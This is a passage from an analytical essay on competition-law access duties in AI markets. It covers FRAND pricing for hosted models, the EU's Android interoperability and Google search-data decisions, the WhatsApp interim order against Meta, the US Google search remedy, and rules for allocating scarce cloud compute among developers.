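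Training data has many owners, each with a small part of what a developer uses, so a court could use the top-down method to set a total payment and divide it among them. Word or image counts would be a poor guide to each owner's share, since a thousand pages of medical research may improve a model more than a million pages of advertising. A developer that trains first and negotiates later is in much the same position as a phone maker that holds out against patent owners. Search data is a special case because regulators have begun to write pricing rules for it.

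The top-down method fails for access to a hosted model. Birch's software runs on one model, so Alder's share of the model royalties is 100%, and the court still has to decide how much of Birch's $100 price should go to the model, which is the question it started with. A percentage borrowed from phone licensing would set the fee too low, because 6% of $100 is $6 and Alder spends $10 running the model for each customer.

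Comparable contracts are more useful, because a court can copy the price Alder already charges other firms. But if those firms all pay $60 because they have no alternative, the court learns only what Alder's market power is worth.

### No promise to enforce

AI developers have made no FRAND promise to a standards body about access to their models. In *Huawei v ZTE* the CJEU relied on every competitor needing the patent and on the owner having promised to license it, so that others could legitimately expect a licence. No standard requires Alder's model, and without a licensing promise from Alder, Birch must meet the much harder tests in *Bronner* and *IMS Health*.

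A 2026 British ruling slightly extends the reach of the FRAND promise. Solicitors Journal's *Tesla v InterDigital* reports that carmakers may challenge the rates of a patent pool, which licenses many owners' patents together, even if the pool's operator has made no promise itself. That could help if a cloud company resold a model whose developer had promised fair terms, but someone would still have to make the original promise.

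Alder has little reason to volunteer a FRAND promise. A patent owner who makes one gets a guaranteed market in return, whereas Alder can sell its model without anyone's approval. A government could ask for the promise in exchange for something Alder wants, such as a public contract or permission for a merger. It could also impose FRAND terms by statute, but that would create an ordinary access duty with a vague price, and the courts would have to work out the details.

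The balance of power also differs. A phone maker can use a patent while it argues about the price, but Alder can cut Birch off in seconds. Hosted models therefore carry a serious risk of hold-up and only a minor risk of hold-out. Any FRAND duty for hosted models should require Alder to keep supplying Birch during a dispute. English patent courts already do something similar with interim licences, which they base on a mid-point approach and can adjust after the final ruling, as WilmerHale explains. If Alder asked for $70 per customer per month and Birch offered $30, Birch would pay $50 until the ruling. If the court then settled on $40, Alder would refund $10 per customer for each month.

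### Licences never run out, but computing does

A patent owner can license one more phone maker at almost no cost and without taking anything from the others. Licensing a model's weights is nearly the same, because the developer can copy them cheaply, though it cannot easily get them back once it has shared them. But a hosted model is a continuing service. Each answer uses chips that Alder could have used for someone else, and Alder must keep the servers running, fix faults and decide when to replace the model.

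Suppose Alder, a dominant AI firm, has enough computing capacity for 2.5 million customers, but 3 million want service. It has to turn people away, give everyone a sixth less, or raise the price until enough of them leave. A price rise that would look like hold-up from a patent owner may be a reasonable way to ration chips, and a court would struggle to tell which it was. FRAND law has no rule for sharing out a shortage, because a patent owner can license any number of users. A contract for model access would need such a rule, such as a term that cuts service to Alder's own drafting software by the same sixth as service to Birch, a rival that uses Alder's model.

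## Opening phones, messaging and search data to rival AI assistants

Alder has to ration its chips, but a phone can give ten assistants access to its microphone and home button almost as easily as one. Most existing access duties for AI assistants are therefore duties to connect. They bind Google and Meta, and nearly all come from the European Union.

### Connecting, supplying and moving data

Interoperability is the ability of different firms' products to work together. It is vertical when a phone lets an outside assistant send an email from the user's account, and horizontal when someone on one messaging app can write to a friend on another. Data portability lets users move their own data from one service to another.

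A duty to supply requires a firm to hand over something its rival uses or builds on, while an interoperability duty only requires it to provide a working connection. An extra connection usually costs the owner little, so a law can reasonably require it to be free. But connections break easily because the platform's owner can redesign its side at any time. Portability is a weaker duty because a rival gets nothing until a user asks to transfer their data.

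The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes all these duties on firms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires free and effective interoperability with operating system features. Article 7 requires large messaging services to connect with rival ones, and Article 6(9) covers portability. Article 6(11), on search data, is closer to a duty to supply, and it lets the gatekeeper charge fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) prices.

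These articles are short and leave much to argue about. The European Commission can issue a specification decision, which tells a gatekeeper in detail how to comply without finding a breach or imposing a fine. It issued two to Google on 16 July 2026 and announced them in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

### Eleven features of Android

About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone. Suppose one of them is driving home and asks Birch's new voice assistant to order her usual curry. The assistant has to detect its name with the screen off, look up her usual order, operate the delivery app and keep running in the background. Android gives only Gemini, Google's own assistant, access to many of the features these steps require. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that a gap at any one of these stages would make competition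 unrealistic.

The decision covers eleven features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes:

| Feature | What it lets a rival assistant do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
| Always-on hotword | Respond to its own name, even with the screen off | No |
| Central access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and have chosen to share | Yes |
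| Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen, location and other signals to offer help unprompted | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured integration | Perform tasks that apps make available, including Google apps such as Gmail and Maps | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate an app in a background window as a person would | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
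| Existing on-device models | Call the small AI models already on the phone, on equal terms with Google's services | No |
| Its own on-device models | Install and run other models on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Wolters Kluwer counts twelve because it lists integration with Google's own services separately.

Google must provide all of these free of charge, on phones from every manufacturer, and they must work as well for rivals as for Google. It cannot reserve them for whichever assistant is the default. When Google adds a function to a feature, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services do.

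The decision doesn't open the default position. Phone makers may still preinstall an assistant, make it the default and charge for doing so. Birch's assistant could therefore match Gemini in every function and still reach only the people who look for it.

Google must deliver the changes in Android 18 by 1 August 2027. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their names at the same time.

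### A certificate from a competitor

Google may require an assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity standards before it can use the five restricted features. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks. Independent certifiers will also assess applicants.

The Commission's draft of April 2026 contained no such certification scheme. Wolters Kluwer objects that Google can now decide which competitors get the features that matter most to them. Google also approves the independent certifiers and appoints the body that hears appeals. It may judge whether an assistant has "advanced reasoning capabilities" and is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", neither of which has an obvious test. It can also suspend a certified assistant on evidence of harmful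 practices. In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission refused to leave such choices to the gatekeeper, because outsiders cannot verify whether its distrust of a rival is justified.

Assistants call for more caution than the connected devices in the Apple case, because one that can read messages and operate a banking app in a background window could do great damage if a criminal tricked it with a hidden instruction. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission probably had this kind of risk in mind. The risk justifies requiring a certificate, but not letting a competitor issue it, since an independent body with published tests could protect users just as well. The choice of restricted features is also odd. An uncertified assistant may receive a live feed from the camera and microphone, with the user's consent, but may not turn off Bluetooth.

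The Commission softened the draft in other ways too:

- It moved the main deadline from early 2027 to August 2027.
- It dropped proactive suggestions as a separate feature, although context-aware intelligence still lets rivals build their own version.
- It will publish fewer of Google's progress reports. Google must supply public versions of the final report on each feature, but of the others only if the Commission asks.
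- It removed several references to APIs. The draft told Google to create or open an API through which a rival could register its hotword, while the final version only requires "the ability" to do so.

The change in wording may matter most. An outside developer can test a documented API by calling it and comparing the result with the documentation, but it's harder to prove that Google has failed to provide an ability. This and the missing reports make it harder for rivals to catch discrimination themselves, so the Commission will have to find more of it.

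Google has challenged both July decisions at the EU's General Court, arguing that they weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Apple, which has its own duties under Article 6(7), had already objected to the Android draft, complaining among other things that the Commission wanted to extend interoperability beyond the ways a gatekeeper uses its own features. If Apple is right, Birch could demand the access it needs to copy Gemini's features but not the access it needs to build features that Gemini lacks, which would be a strange result for a law meant to encourage new products.

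### Which chatbots can get Google's search data

Search engines use people's clicks to improve their rankings. If most people who type "jaguar" click on the car maker, the engine can rank the car maker higher next time. Google has had more than 90% of the European search market for decades, so it has data on huge numbers of rare queries that a small engine may never receive. Chatbots need the same kind of data when they search the web before answering. The European Commission wants to stop Google's advantage in search from spreading to its chatbots, according to the Commission's page on search data, *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

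Google has offered rivals a search dataset since March 2024. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the dataset had one licensee, which bought only a small sample. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months, which removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries. The data was four and a half months old on average, and a quarter's data for the whole European Economic Area cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million.

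Google wanted to exclude chatbots on the ground that they are virtual assistants and not search engines. The Commission replied that a chatbot's search component crawls, indexes and ranks web pages as any search engine does, even if it forms part of a larger product. A chatbot that searches the web can therefore qualify if its provider meets these conditions:

- It has offered search in the EU for at least two years, or is less than two years old and has raised more than €50 million.
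- It had at least 50,000 average monthly users in the EU over the past year.
- It is not under EU sanctions, and no country that poses a serious cyber-security or data-protection risk controls it.
- It can protect the data to European standards and passes an independent audit, both before it receives anything and every year afterwards.

A small team with an excellent search engine and €2 million would have to wait two years. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* criticises this financial hurdle and the decision to let Google assess whether a foreign state controls an applicant, a job governments normally do.

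Successful applicants get the queries, the results Google showed and their positions on the page, and what users did next, including clicks, hovering and time spent. The data covers searches that Google answered with AI Overviews (the summaries above its results) and the first query of each session in AI Mode (its conversational search). The Commission left Gemini's data for later talks. Google must send the data in daily batches, at least seven days after each search, and each recipient can have it for up to five years.

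Google does not have to share its algorithms. Recipients may not use the data to train general-purpose AI models, profile consumers for advertising or systematically copy Google's results. OpenAI could therefore use the data to help ChatGPT find better web pages, but not to train its next GPT model. Auditors will have to check that a company that both runs a search service and trains models uses the data only for search.

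### Rare queries and privacy

Before sharing any data, Google must alter it in several steps:

1. It removes account names, IP addresses, exact times and other details that could tie a query to a person or connect that person's queries to each other.
2. It deletes unusually long queries and those with rare terms, such as full names, street addresses or passwords.
3. It generalises or deletes records until every user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, device type and language. The April draft had required only 50.

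Recipients may see up to three related queries in a row, because people often rephrase a search that fails. They must keep the data in a separate computing environment and may not combine it with anything else.

If one person searches for "left-handed violin teacher afraid of dogs", Google's old rule would drop the query because fewer than 30 people have typed it. The new rule could keep it because each word is common. Unusual combinations like this are the most useful to small search engines, but they are also a privacy risk, as Wolters Kluwer notes. In 2006, journalists identified people in supposedly anonymous AOL search logs by reading their searches in sequence. The limit of three queries makes this much harder.

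Google argues that the data must be fully anonymous before it leaves the company's servers, and that contracts and audits cannot make up for weak technical protection. In April it told Politico that its security team needed less than two hours to link queries to named users under the draft rules. That was a serious warning, but the Commission has since tightened those rules considerably. Google also contacted more than 60 outside parties about the public consultation and confirmed that it had paid several of the respondents. The Commission says it judged every submission on its merits.

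Other critics doubt that the data will be useful enough. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) notes that deleting rare queries lowers the value of the rest, and calls for evidence that each type of data would materially improve rivals' results. By contrast, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) predicts that the data will lower the barriers that Google's scale creates. Google's old offer is little help in judging who is right, because it left out nearly all the rare queries.

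### Paying for the cost of sharing

The Commission's formula bases the price on the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, whereas Google had based it on what comparable data sold for. The formula adds a return on the capital this requires, capped at Google's average cost of capital. It excludes the cost of collecting the data unless Google shows that its own use of the data cannot cover that cost. In that case, or if the recipient is itself very large, Google may add a margin, but never for small and medium-sized companies.

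Suppose preparing the dataset costs Google €10 million up front and €3 million in each later year, and five companies qualify at the start. Each would pay €2 million up front and €600,000 in each later year, plus its own connection costs and the return on capital. If only two qualified, those shares would rise to €5 million and €1.5 million. A startup's price therefore depends partly on how many other companies sign up.

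A cost-based price for Google's data is still easier to calculate than TELRIC was for telephone lines, because nobody has to imagine an ideal network. But Wolters Kluwer warns that at such a price Google would be tempted to delay sharing or make the data less useful, since sharing would earn it almost nothing and strengthen its competitors. A phone patent owner, by contrast, wants licensees and is tempted to overcharge them. The decision provides no interim access during a price dispute, unlike the interim licences in English patent cases.

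Google must finalise its price offer and begin sharing search data in January 2027. It challenged the order in court on 29 September 2026, warning of "irreversible harm" (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026), and asked for the order to be suspended while the case is heard (The News International, *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*, 2026). The request has some merit, because a later victory could not undo what rivals had learned from the data. But a suspension would hurt rivals, who would go without the data for years while the market for AI search changes quickly.

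### WhatsApp: from a ban to a fee

Meta used to let outside AI assistants talk to people on WhatsApp through its Business API, which companies such as travel agents use to answer customers. ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia were available this way. Most of the dates below come from Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* and the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

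- **15 October 2025.** Meta changes its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from the API, with effect from 15 January 2026. Only its own assistant, Meta AI, will remain.
- **4 December 2025.** The Commission opens an investigation.
- **9 February 2026.** The Commission warns Meta that it may order interim measures, which apply while an investigation continues.
- **4 March 2026.** Meta readmits rivals but charges them a fee.
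- **15 April 2026.** The Commission reaches the preliminary view that the fee is equivalent to the ban.
- **May 2026.** Meta offers one month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.
- **9 June 2026.** The Commission orders Meta to restore the terms that applied before the ban, within five working days.

The Commission relied on ordinary competition law because no duty in the DMA covered the case. The law firm Steptoe explains that Article 7 opens WhatsApp to rival messaging services (horizontal access), whereas ChatGPT wanted to run on WhatsApp as a business user (vertical access).

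Charging a fee is not normally a refusal, but the Commission found this one too high for competitors to sustain, so they remained shut out in practice (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Suppose Meta charged five cents for every reply. A travel agent sending a customer four replies would pay 20 cents, while an assistant sending a user twenty replies a day would pay €30 a month, more than a typical chatbot subscription. Meta AI would owe such a fee only to its own parent company, as in a margin squeeze.

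The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fees had restored meaningful access. The order includes free service messages, which are the replies a business sends to people who write to it.

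Meta's strongest legal argument is that its rivals do not need WhatsApp, since anyone can open ChatGPT in its own app. Meta would probably win on that point under *Bronner*. The Commission instead treated the ban as withdrawing access to something Meta had built for outsiders and already opened to them, and the legal test for that is easier to meet. Steptoe still expects a dispute over indispensability before any final decision. It also notes that a court suspended the Commission's 2001 interim measures against IMS Health within months.

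Meta publicly complained that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies could now use a paid product for free, and called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026)). This is a reasonable objection to free access as a permanent rule. OpenAI can afford to pay something, and a moderate fee with an exemption for small firms would protect new entrants just as well. As a temporary measure, though, free access avoids the need to work out a fair price first. Ribera pointed out that Meta only had to return to terms it had chosen itself.

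Meta appealed to the General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest.

### The American search remedy

In the United States, a duty to share search data came from a lawsuit the Justice Department filed against Google in October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta held that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. Google had paid Apple, Samsung and others billions of dollars to be their default search engine.

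The Justice Department asked Mehta to order Google to sell its Chrome browser. He declined in September 2025, partly because Google had not used its ownership of Chrome to impose the illegal restraints. He was also reluctant to intervene drastically while chatbots were already bringing new competition to search. He instead ordered six years of conduct remedies, including two access duties towards "qualified competitors". Any company, including an AI company, can qualify if it meets data-security standards, poses no risk to national security and shows that it plans to compete in search.

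- **Data sharing.** Google must give them a one-time copy of part of its search index, its catalogue of web pages, and some data on how users interact with results. It can keep its advertising data.
- **Syndication.** Google must sell them its search results for five years on ordinary commercial terms, so that they can serve users while they build their own engines. In the first year they may use Google's results for up to 40% of their queries, and the limit then falls.

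These duties resemble the 1996 Telecommunications Act's requirements that incumbents lease parts of their networks and allow resale of their services. Syndication helps a new search engine immediately but could leave it dependent on Google, which is why the limit falls over time. The index copy would help a new engine decide which pages to visit, but it would soon be out of date. The European order provides a continuing supply of new user data, but no index or finished results. A startup with access to both the American and European remedies would be much better off than with either alone.

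Mehta also dealt with default positions, which the Android decision does not address. Google can no longer make exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or the Gemini app, and its default contracts can last no more than one year. Google can still pay for placement, because Mehta worried that phone makers and independent browsers would suffer if the payments stopped.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the data-sharing and syndication duties. The Justice Department filed its own appeal in February.

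### Open protocols connect assistants to tools

Companies also connect assistants to other software voluntarily. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Under MCP, the company behind a calendar runs a server that lists what an assistant can do with it, such as finding a free hour or booking a meeting. The assistant reads the list, sends a request in a standard format and gets back a result. Because each company builds its own side of a common protocol once, connecting ten assistants to a hundred services takes 110 implementations instead of up to a thousand separate connectors.

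OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in 2025, and Anthropic later handed it to a foundation that several companies support. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets AI agents from different companies pass tasks to each other.

MCP is an open format, but it doesn't require a company to open its service. The calendar company still decides whether to run a server, which functions to include, who may connect and what to charge. It could let its own assistant book meetings while Birch's can only read them. Meta could have supported MCP fully and still banned ChatGPT from WhatsApp. A protocol also doesn't let a rival assistant launch from a phone's home button. A useful rule would require a dominant service to offer outside assistants every function it offers its own. MCP would make that rule cheaper to follow and easier to check, because anyone could compare the functions available to each.

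### Taking a user's history elsewhere

An assistant that has stored details of its user's allergies, colleagues and writing style is hard to leave. European data-protection law entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company. OpenAI lets users download their conversations, and Anthropic's Claude can import a summary of the user written by another assistant. Someone switching from Alder's assistant to Birch's could therefore take years of conversations with them.

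Birch's assistant would still have to work out what matters in thousands of pages. Alder would not have to hand over the conclusions its assistant had drawn about the user, who would also have to reconnect her email and calendar. A summary is easier to use than a full record, but the old assistant writes it and may leave things out.

The copy also starts to go out of date immediately if she keeps using both assistants. The DMA addresses this by requiring gatekeepers to provide continuous, real-time access to a user's data. But the duty covers only designated services, and Gemini is not among the Google services the Commission designated in 2023. If it were, its users could try a rival for a few months without having to tell both assistants the same things.

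## Fair access to chips and cloud computing

Unlike a duty to connect, a duty to share compute takes capacity from whoever would otherwise have used it, at least until somebody builds more. Most people who want to regulate the cloud focus on prices and contracts and say less about who should wait during a shortage.

### How developers obtain compute

A developer can buy chips and run them in its own data centre, as Meta does, or rent them from a cloud company. Renting lets both startups and large companies avoid big upfront costs, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *How To Promote Greater Competition for Cloud Computing* (2025) points out. Either way, the chips come from a designer such as Nvidia. When orders exceed supply, the designer chooses which to fill first, and it may have a stake in the outcome. Ramzanali (2025) notes in *How to Regulate the Cloud* that Nvidia has entered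 the cloud business itself and has invested in CoreWeave and Nebius, two smaller cloud companies.

Cloud customers can rent chips as they need them or commit to paying for a fixed amount over several years. A commitment gives the customer a discount and the provider a steady income, which helps it finance new data centres. The US Federal Trade Commission, an antitrust agency, reports in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that Google publicly offered about 56% off some AI computing for a three-year commitment. A startup that cannot predict even next month's needs has to pay more and may find no chips available.

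The largest AI developers often sign cloud contracts with companies that also invest in them. By January 2025, Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had put $8 billion and $2.55 billion into Anthropic. In return, the developers promised to spend billions on their investors' clouds. Anthropic's commitments were at least $4 billion for Amazon and $3 billion for Google.

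Suppose Elm, a cloud company, invests $4 billion in Alder, and Alder promises to spend $3 billion of it on Elm's cloud. If the computing costs Elm $2 billion to provide, the stake costs Elm a net $3 billion, while an ordinary investor would pay $4 billion for it. But this advantage depends on Elm having chips to spare. If other customers would have paid $3 billion for the same computing, Elm gives up $1 billion of profit from them, and the stake costs it $4 billion.

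### What the FTC found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. It found that several of the companies may have seen their investment and cloud deals as linked, although one cloud company had said publicly that it made them separately. One cloud company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

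The documents also describe a severe shortage. One provider complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate amount of its scarce chips, which was "driving hoarding behavior". In late 2023, developers reported waiting months to rent AI chips from the major clouds. One told reporters it was impossible to get access without an existing contract or advance payment.

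Ramzanali cites the study as finding that one large cloud company put a big AI partner's need for scarce chips ahead of a startup's. The text the FTC published in January 2025 does not describe such a case. It quotes a provider that wrote in 2023 that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" because they needed short bursts of capacity and could not sign long contracts. FTC staff also saw indications that the partnerships' large needs had sometimes left too little for other developers. This is good evidence that startups went without chips, but not that a provider withheld them to weaken its partner's competitors. A provider with no stake in any developer might also have preferred a customer who signed a five-year contract.

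Switching cloud providers is slow for developers. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and it appears to have still been moving 17 months later. Software written for Nvidia's chips must be changed to run on Amazon's, and developers that relied on chips designed by Amazon or Google could rent them only from those companies' clouds.

Cloud companies also learn a lot about the developers they supply. According to the FTC, one cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Some of this information, such as a developer's revenue and customer numbers, could help a cloud company that sells competing models.

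The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, or measure the effect on competition. Their documents stop in September 2024. Commissioner Ferguson voted to release the study but dissented in part. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he stressed the promise of AI and warned against regulating it hastily. Some of the partnerships have since become less exclusive. OpenAI now buys computing from several of Microsoft's competitors. In November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, and Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic.

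### Ramzanali's blueprint and utility rules

Ramzanali proposes a federal law for the cloud and includes a sample bill. Its general neutrality rule resembles the one that he and Rajan propose for foundation models. Ramzanali would also ban several specific practices:

- giving preferred customers priority when supply is limited;
- offering discounts for committed spending, or free cloud credits;
- charging customers to move their data out;
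- bundling cloud services with unrelated products;
- using customers' private data to copy their products.

Cloud companies would have to publish their policies on prices, discounts, refusals of service and priority in a shortage. This may be the most useful part of the rule, because a startup can't challenge its place in the queue without knowing how the company sets priority.

The ban on discounts for committed spending goes too far. Such discounts can lock customers in, but the commitments behind them also help pay for new data centres. A narrower rule could require Elm to offer the same discount to every customer that makes the same commitment. Banning free credits would hurt the startups, students and researchers who receive them. A ban only on credits with exclusivity conditions would address much of the harm that credits cause.

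Ramzanali's proposed law would be better if it covered only companies above a minimum size. A small cloud company has little power to exclude anyone, and it may need a large customer's commitment before it can borrow enough money to build. Ramzanali sets no minimum because he thinks hardly any small firms take part in the market and new entrants should meet the same standards.

An article in Tech Policy Press goes further and proposes regulating cloud companies as public utilities. State utility commissions, which already supervise electricity companies, would enforce transparent prices, equal treatment and interoperability. The article argues that computing suits utility regulation because a provider can meter it and offer everyone much the same service. This is true of chip-hours, but less true of the hundreds of other products cloud companies sell.

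An electricity company normally has to plan enough capacity for its customers, who pay for it through regulated rates. A bare duty to serve would lack both the planning requirement and the regulated rates. A state commission could order Elm to build another data centre but could not order Nvidia or TSMC to produce the chips to fill it. Fifty commissions might also give different instructions to a company that serves the whole country from a few sites.

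Both ideas remain proposals. Ramzanali made the case again in early 2026 in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, and noted that policymakers had so far failed to regulate the industry.

### Exit fees and the European rules

Cloud companies usually let customers bring data in for free but charge them to take it out. At five cents a gigabyte, for example, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would cost $50,000. Ramzanali considers these exit fees excessive and would abolish them. He notes that some providers have announced plans to phase them out, but expects this to have little effect if those providers keep other barriers, such as more expensive software licences for customers who leave.

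The European Union already limits exit fees through the Data Act, whose switching rules have applied since September 2025. Providers can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and then normally have 30 days to complete the move. They may charge no more than the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing. A customer who uses two clouds side by side may still have to pay the cost of moving data between them.

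ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that more choice would preserve cloud customers' bargaining power. The Data Act should help with that, but more for ordinary businesses than for the largest AI developers. Moving even 100 petabytes at five cents a gigabyte would cost $5 million, which is tiny compared with a $4 billion spending commitment. The Act also lets fixed-term contracts include penalties for leaving early, and free switching helps little during a shortage if no other provider has chips available.

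The European Commission is considering stronger duties as well. On 25 June 2026 it took the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure should be designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. Neither meets the Act's usual thresholds for users and revenue, but they are the two largest cloud providers in the EU, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The preliminary view imposes no duties, but a designation would allow the Commission to enforce rules such as unbundling and mandatory interoperability, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*.

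These rules could make it easier to combine AWS with another cloud, but they would not allocate scarce chips. The DMA's duty to give business users fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, not cloud computing. In November 2025, the Commission opened a separate inquiry into whether the Act suits cloud computing.

In Britain, an inquiry group at the Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. It recommended that the authority investigate whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status", a designation that would let it impose conduct rules on each company. The recommendation changed nothing for customers. Holmgren recommends the British law as a model for America in *New British Antitrust Legislation Provide Model for U.S. Tech Regulation*. The law is useful here because it lets the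 authority write rules for a particular company, possibly including one on how that company allocates chips.

### American buyers first

Some members of Congress want chip sellers to give American buyers priority. The GAIN AI Act would have required companies selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern to certify that American buyers had been given the chance to buy first, and that the exports would not delay American orders. The Senate passed a version in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law in December. Nvidia had opposed the measure, saying that the company never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world.

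In January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted part of the idea in its rules for exporting certain chips to China. Sellers must certify that their exports will not delay American orders.

Giving American buyers priority for chips may be defensible on security grounds, but it does little for competition among American firms. If Nvidia has 100 chips to sell and a Chinese company wants 20 of them, a priority rule could make those 20 available to American buyers. But Microsoft could buy all 20, and a startup in Ohio would be no better off.

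### Who waits when capacity runs short

Suppose Elm has 100 units of computing capacity. Its own AI lab wants 60 units, smaller developers together want 50, and Alder, in which Elm has invested, also wants 50. Total demand is 160 units, so at least 60 will go unmet. A duty to serve everyone without unreasonable discrimination does not determine whose demand Elm should leave unmet.

| Rule | Elm's lab | Alder | Smaller developers |
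|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same proportion of what they want | 37.5 | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| Elm's lab first, then proportional shares | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Elm's lab first, then Alder | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Equal shares for each firm, up to what it wants | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The last row assumes that the smaller developers are 50 firms wanting one unit each.

Under the proportional rule, everyone gets 62.5% of what they want. If Elm serves its own lab first, the smaller developers' share falls from 31.25 units to 20, even though Elm treats them the same as Alder. A neutrality rule that covers only outside customers would therefore leave the most important decision, whether to serve its own lab first, up to Elm.

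Ramzanali's ban on favouring preferred customers would stop Elm from serving Alder before the others. But the ban exempts fully private clouds, so without further rules Elm might try to reserve 60 units as a private cloud for its lab and offer the public only 40. His separate proposal to stop cloud companies from owning AI businesses would prevent this, because Elm's lab would become another outside customer.

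Railroads faced a similar problem when they ran short of coal cars. The Illinois Central divided its cars among the mines but didn't count those it sent to collect its own fuel, so mines that supplied the railroad got more than their share. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which enforced the 1887 Act, ordered the railroad to count those cars, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1910. FERC compromised when it opened the power lines in 1996. A utility could reserve existing capacity for its own retail customers, but if it cut service in an emergency, it had to treat those customers and outside customers with firm contracts comparably.

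Proportional sharing, however, rewards exaggeration. If Alder asks for 100 units instead of 50, its share rises from 31.25 to almost 48, and the smaller developers' share falls to about 24. Elm could discourage this by making customers pay for whatever they request, but that would favour the richest customers. Equal shares remove the reason to exaggerate, but Alder could then split itself into several companies and claim a share for each.

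Some customers also cannot use a partial share. A training run that needs 50 units working together may be impossible with 31.25. Customers could take turns using the whole system, but someone would still have to go last. Some uses, such as a hospital's, also deserve priority regardless of who asked first. Ramzanali wants the government to designate the cloud as critical infrastructure, partly because the designation would help it allocate capacity for defence.

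An auction would avoid many of these decisions by giving the chips to the highest bidders. But Elm's lab would be paying Elm, so outbidding a rival would cost the company only the revenue the rival would have paid. Elm might accept that loss to keep a promising competitor out of the market.

The most workable rule would probably leave existing contracts alone, count Elm's own lab as a customer when allocating uncommitted capacity, and reserve a small part of that capacity for short rentals. If Elm reserved ten units, startups could get the bursts of computing that the FTC's documents describe, and Elm could still sign long contracts for the other 90.

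### The case against sharing duties

The simplest objection is that the shortage may end by itself. Microsoft spent $19 billion on data centres and other capital projects in a single quarter of 2024, Google spent $13 billion, and both said that most of it was for computing. If Elm expanded to 160 units and demand stayed the same, it could serve everyone and the allocation rule would have no effect. But demand has grown too, and both Microsoft and Amazon said in 2024 that they could not meet demand for AI computing despite their spending. Applying the rule only during a declared shortage would address this objection without relying on a forecast.

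Competition in chips is another reason for caution. Google's and Amazon's chips give developers an alternative to Nvidia, and Anthropic has used both. A developer that can move its work between several kinds of chip is much less vulnerable to any one supplier. The benefit is smaller for a startup that cannot afford to rewrite its software. The extra chips also added little choice of cloud company while Amazon and Google offered them only through their own clouds. Google has since begun placing its chips in other companies' data centres.

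The most serious objection is that a duty to share capacity will discourage companies from building it. Under proportional sharing, Elm's lab gets 37.5 units and needs 22.5 more. If Elm builds 22.5 units, its lab gets only about 8.4 of them. Elm has to build 60 units for its lab to get the full 22.5, and the other 37.5 go to outside customers.

As with access to Alder's model, how much the duty deters investment depends on the price, which a regulator using cost-based pricing may set too low. A price cap would also remove a signal that more capacity is worth building. The duty would deter investment more if it overrode long contracts, because Alder would not pay in advance for chips that a regulator could give to someone else.

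During a shortage, society wants Elm and its competitors to build as much capacity as they profitably can. Rules on exit fees, secret discounts and the order in which customers are served put little of that investment at risk, but a duty to hand over capacity at a regulated price could threaten much of it.

### Public compute in India

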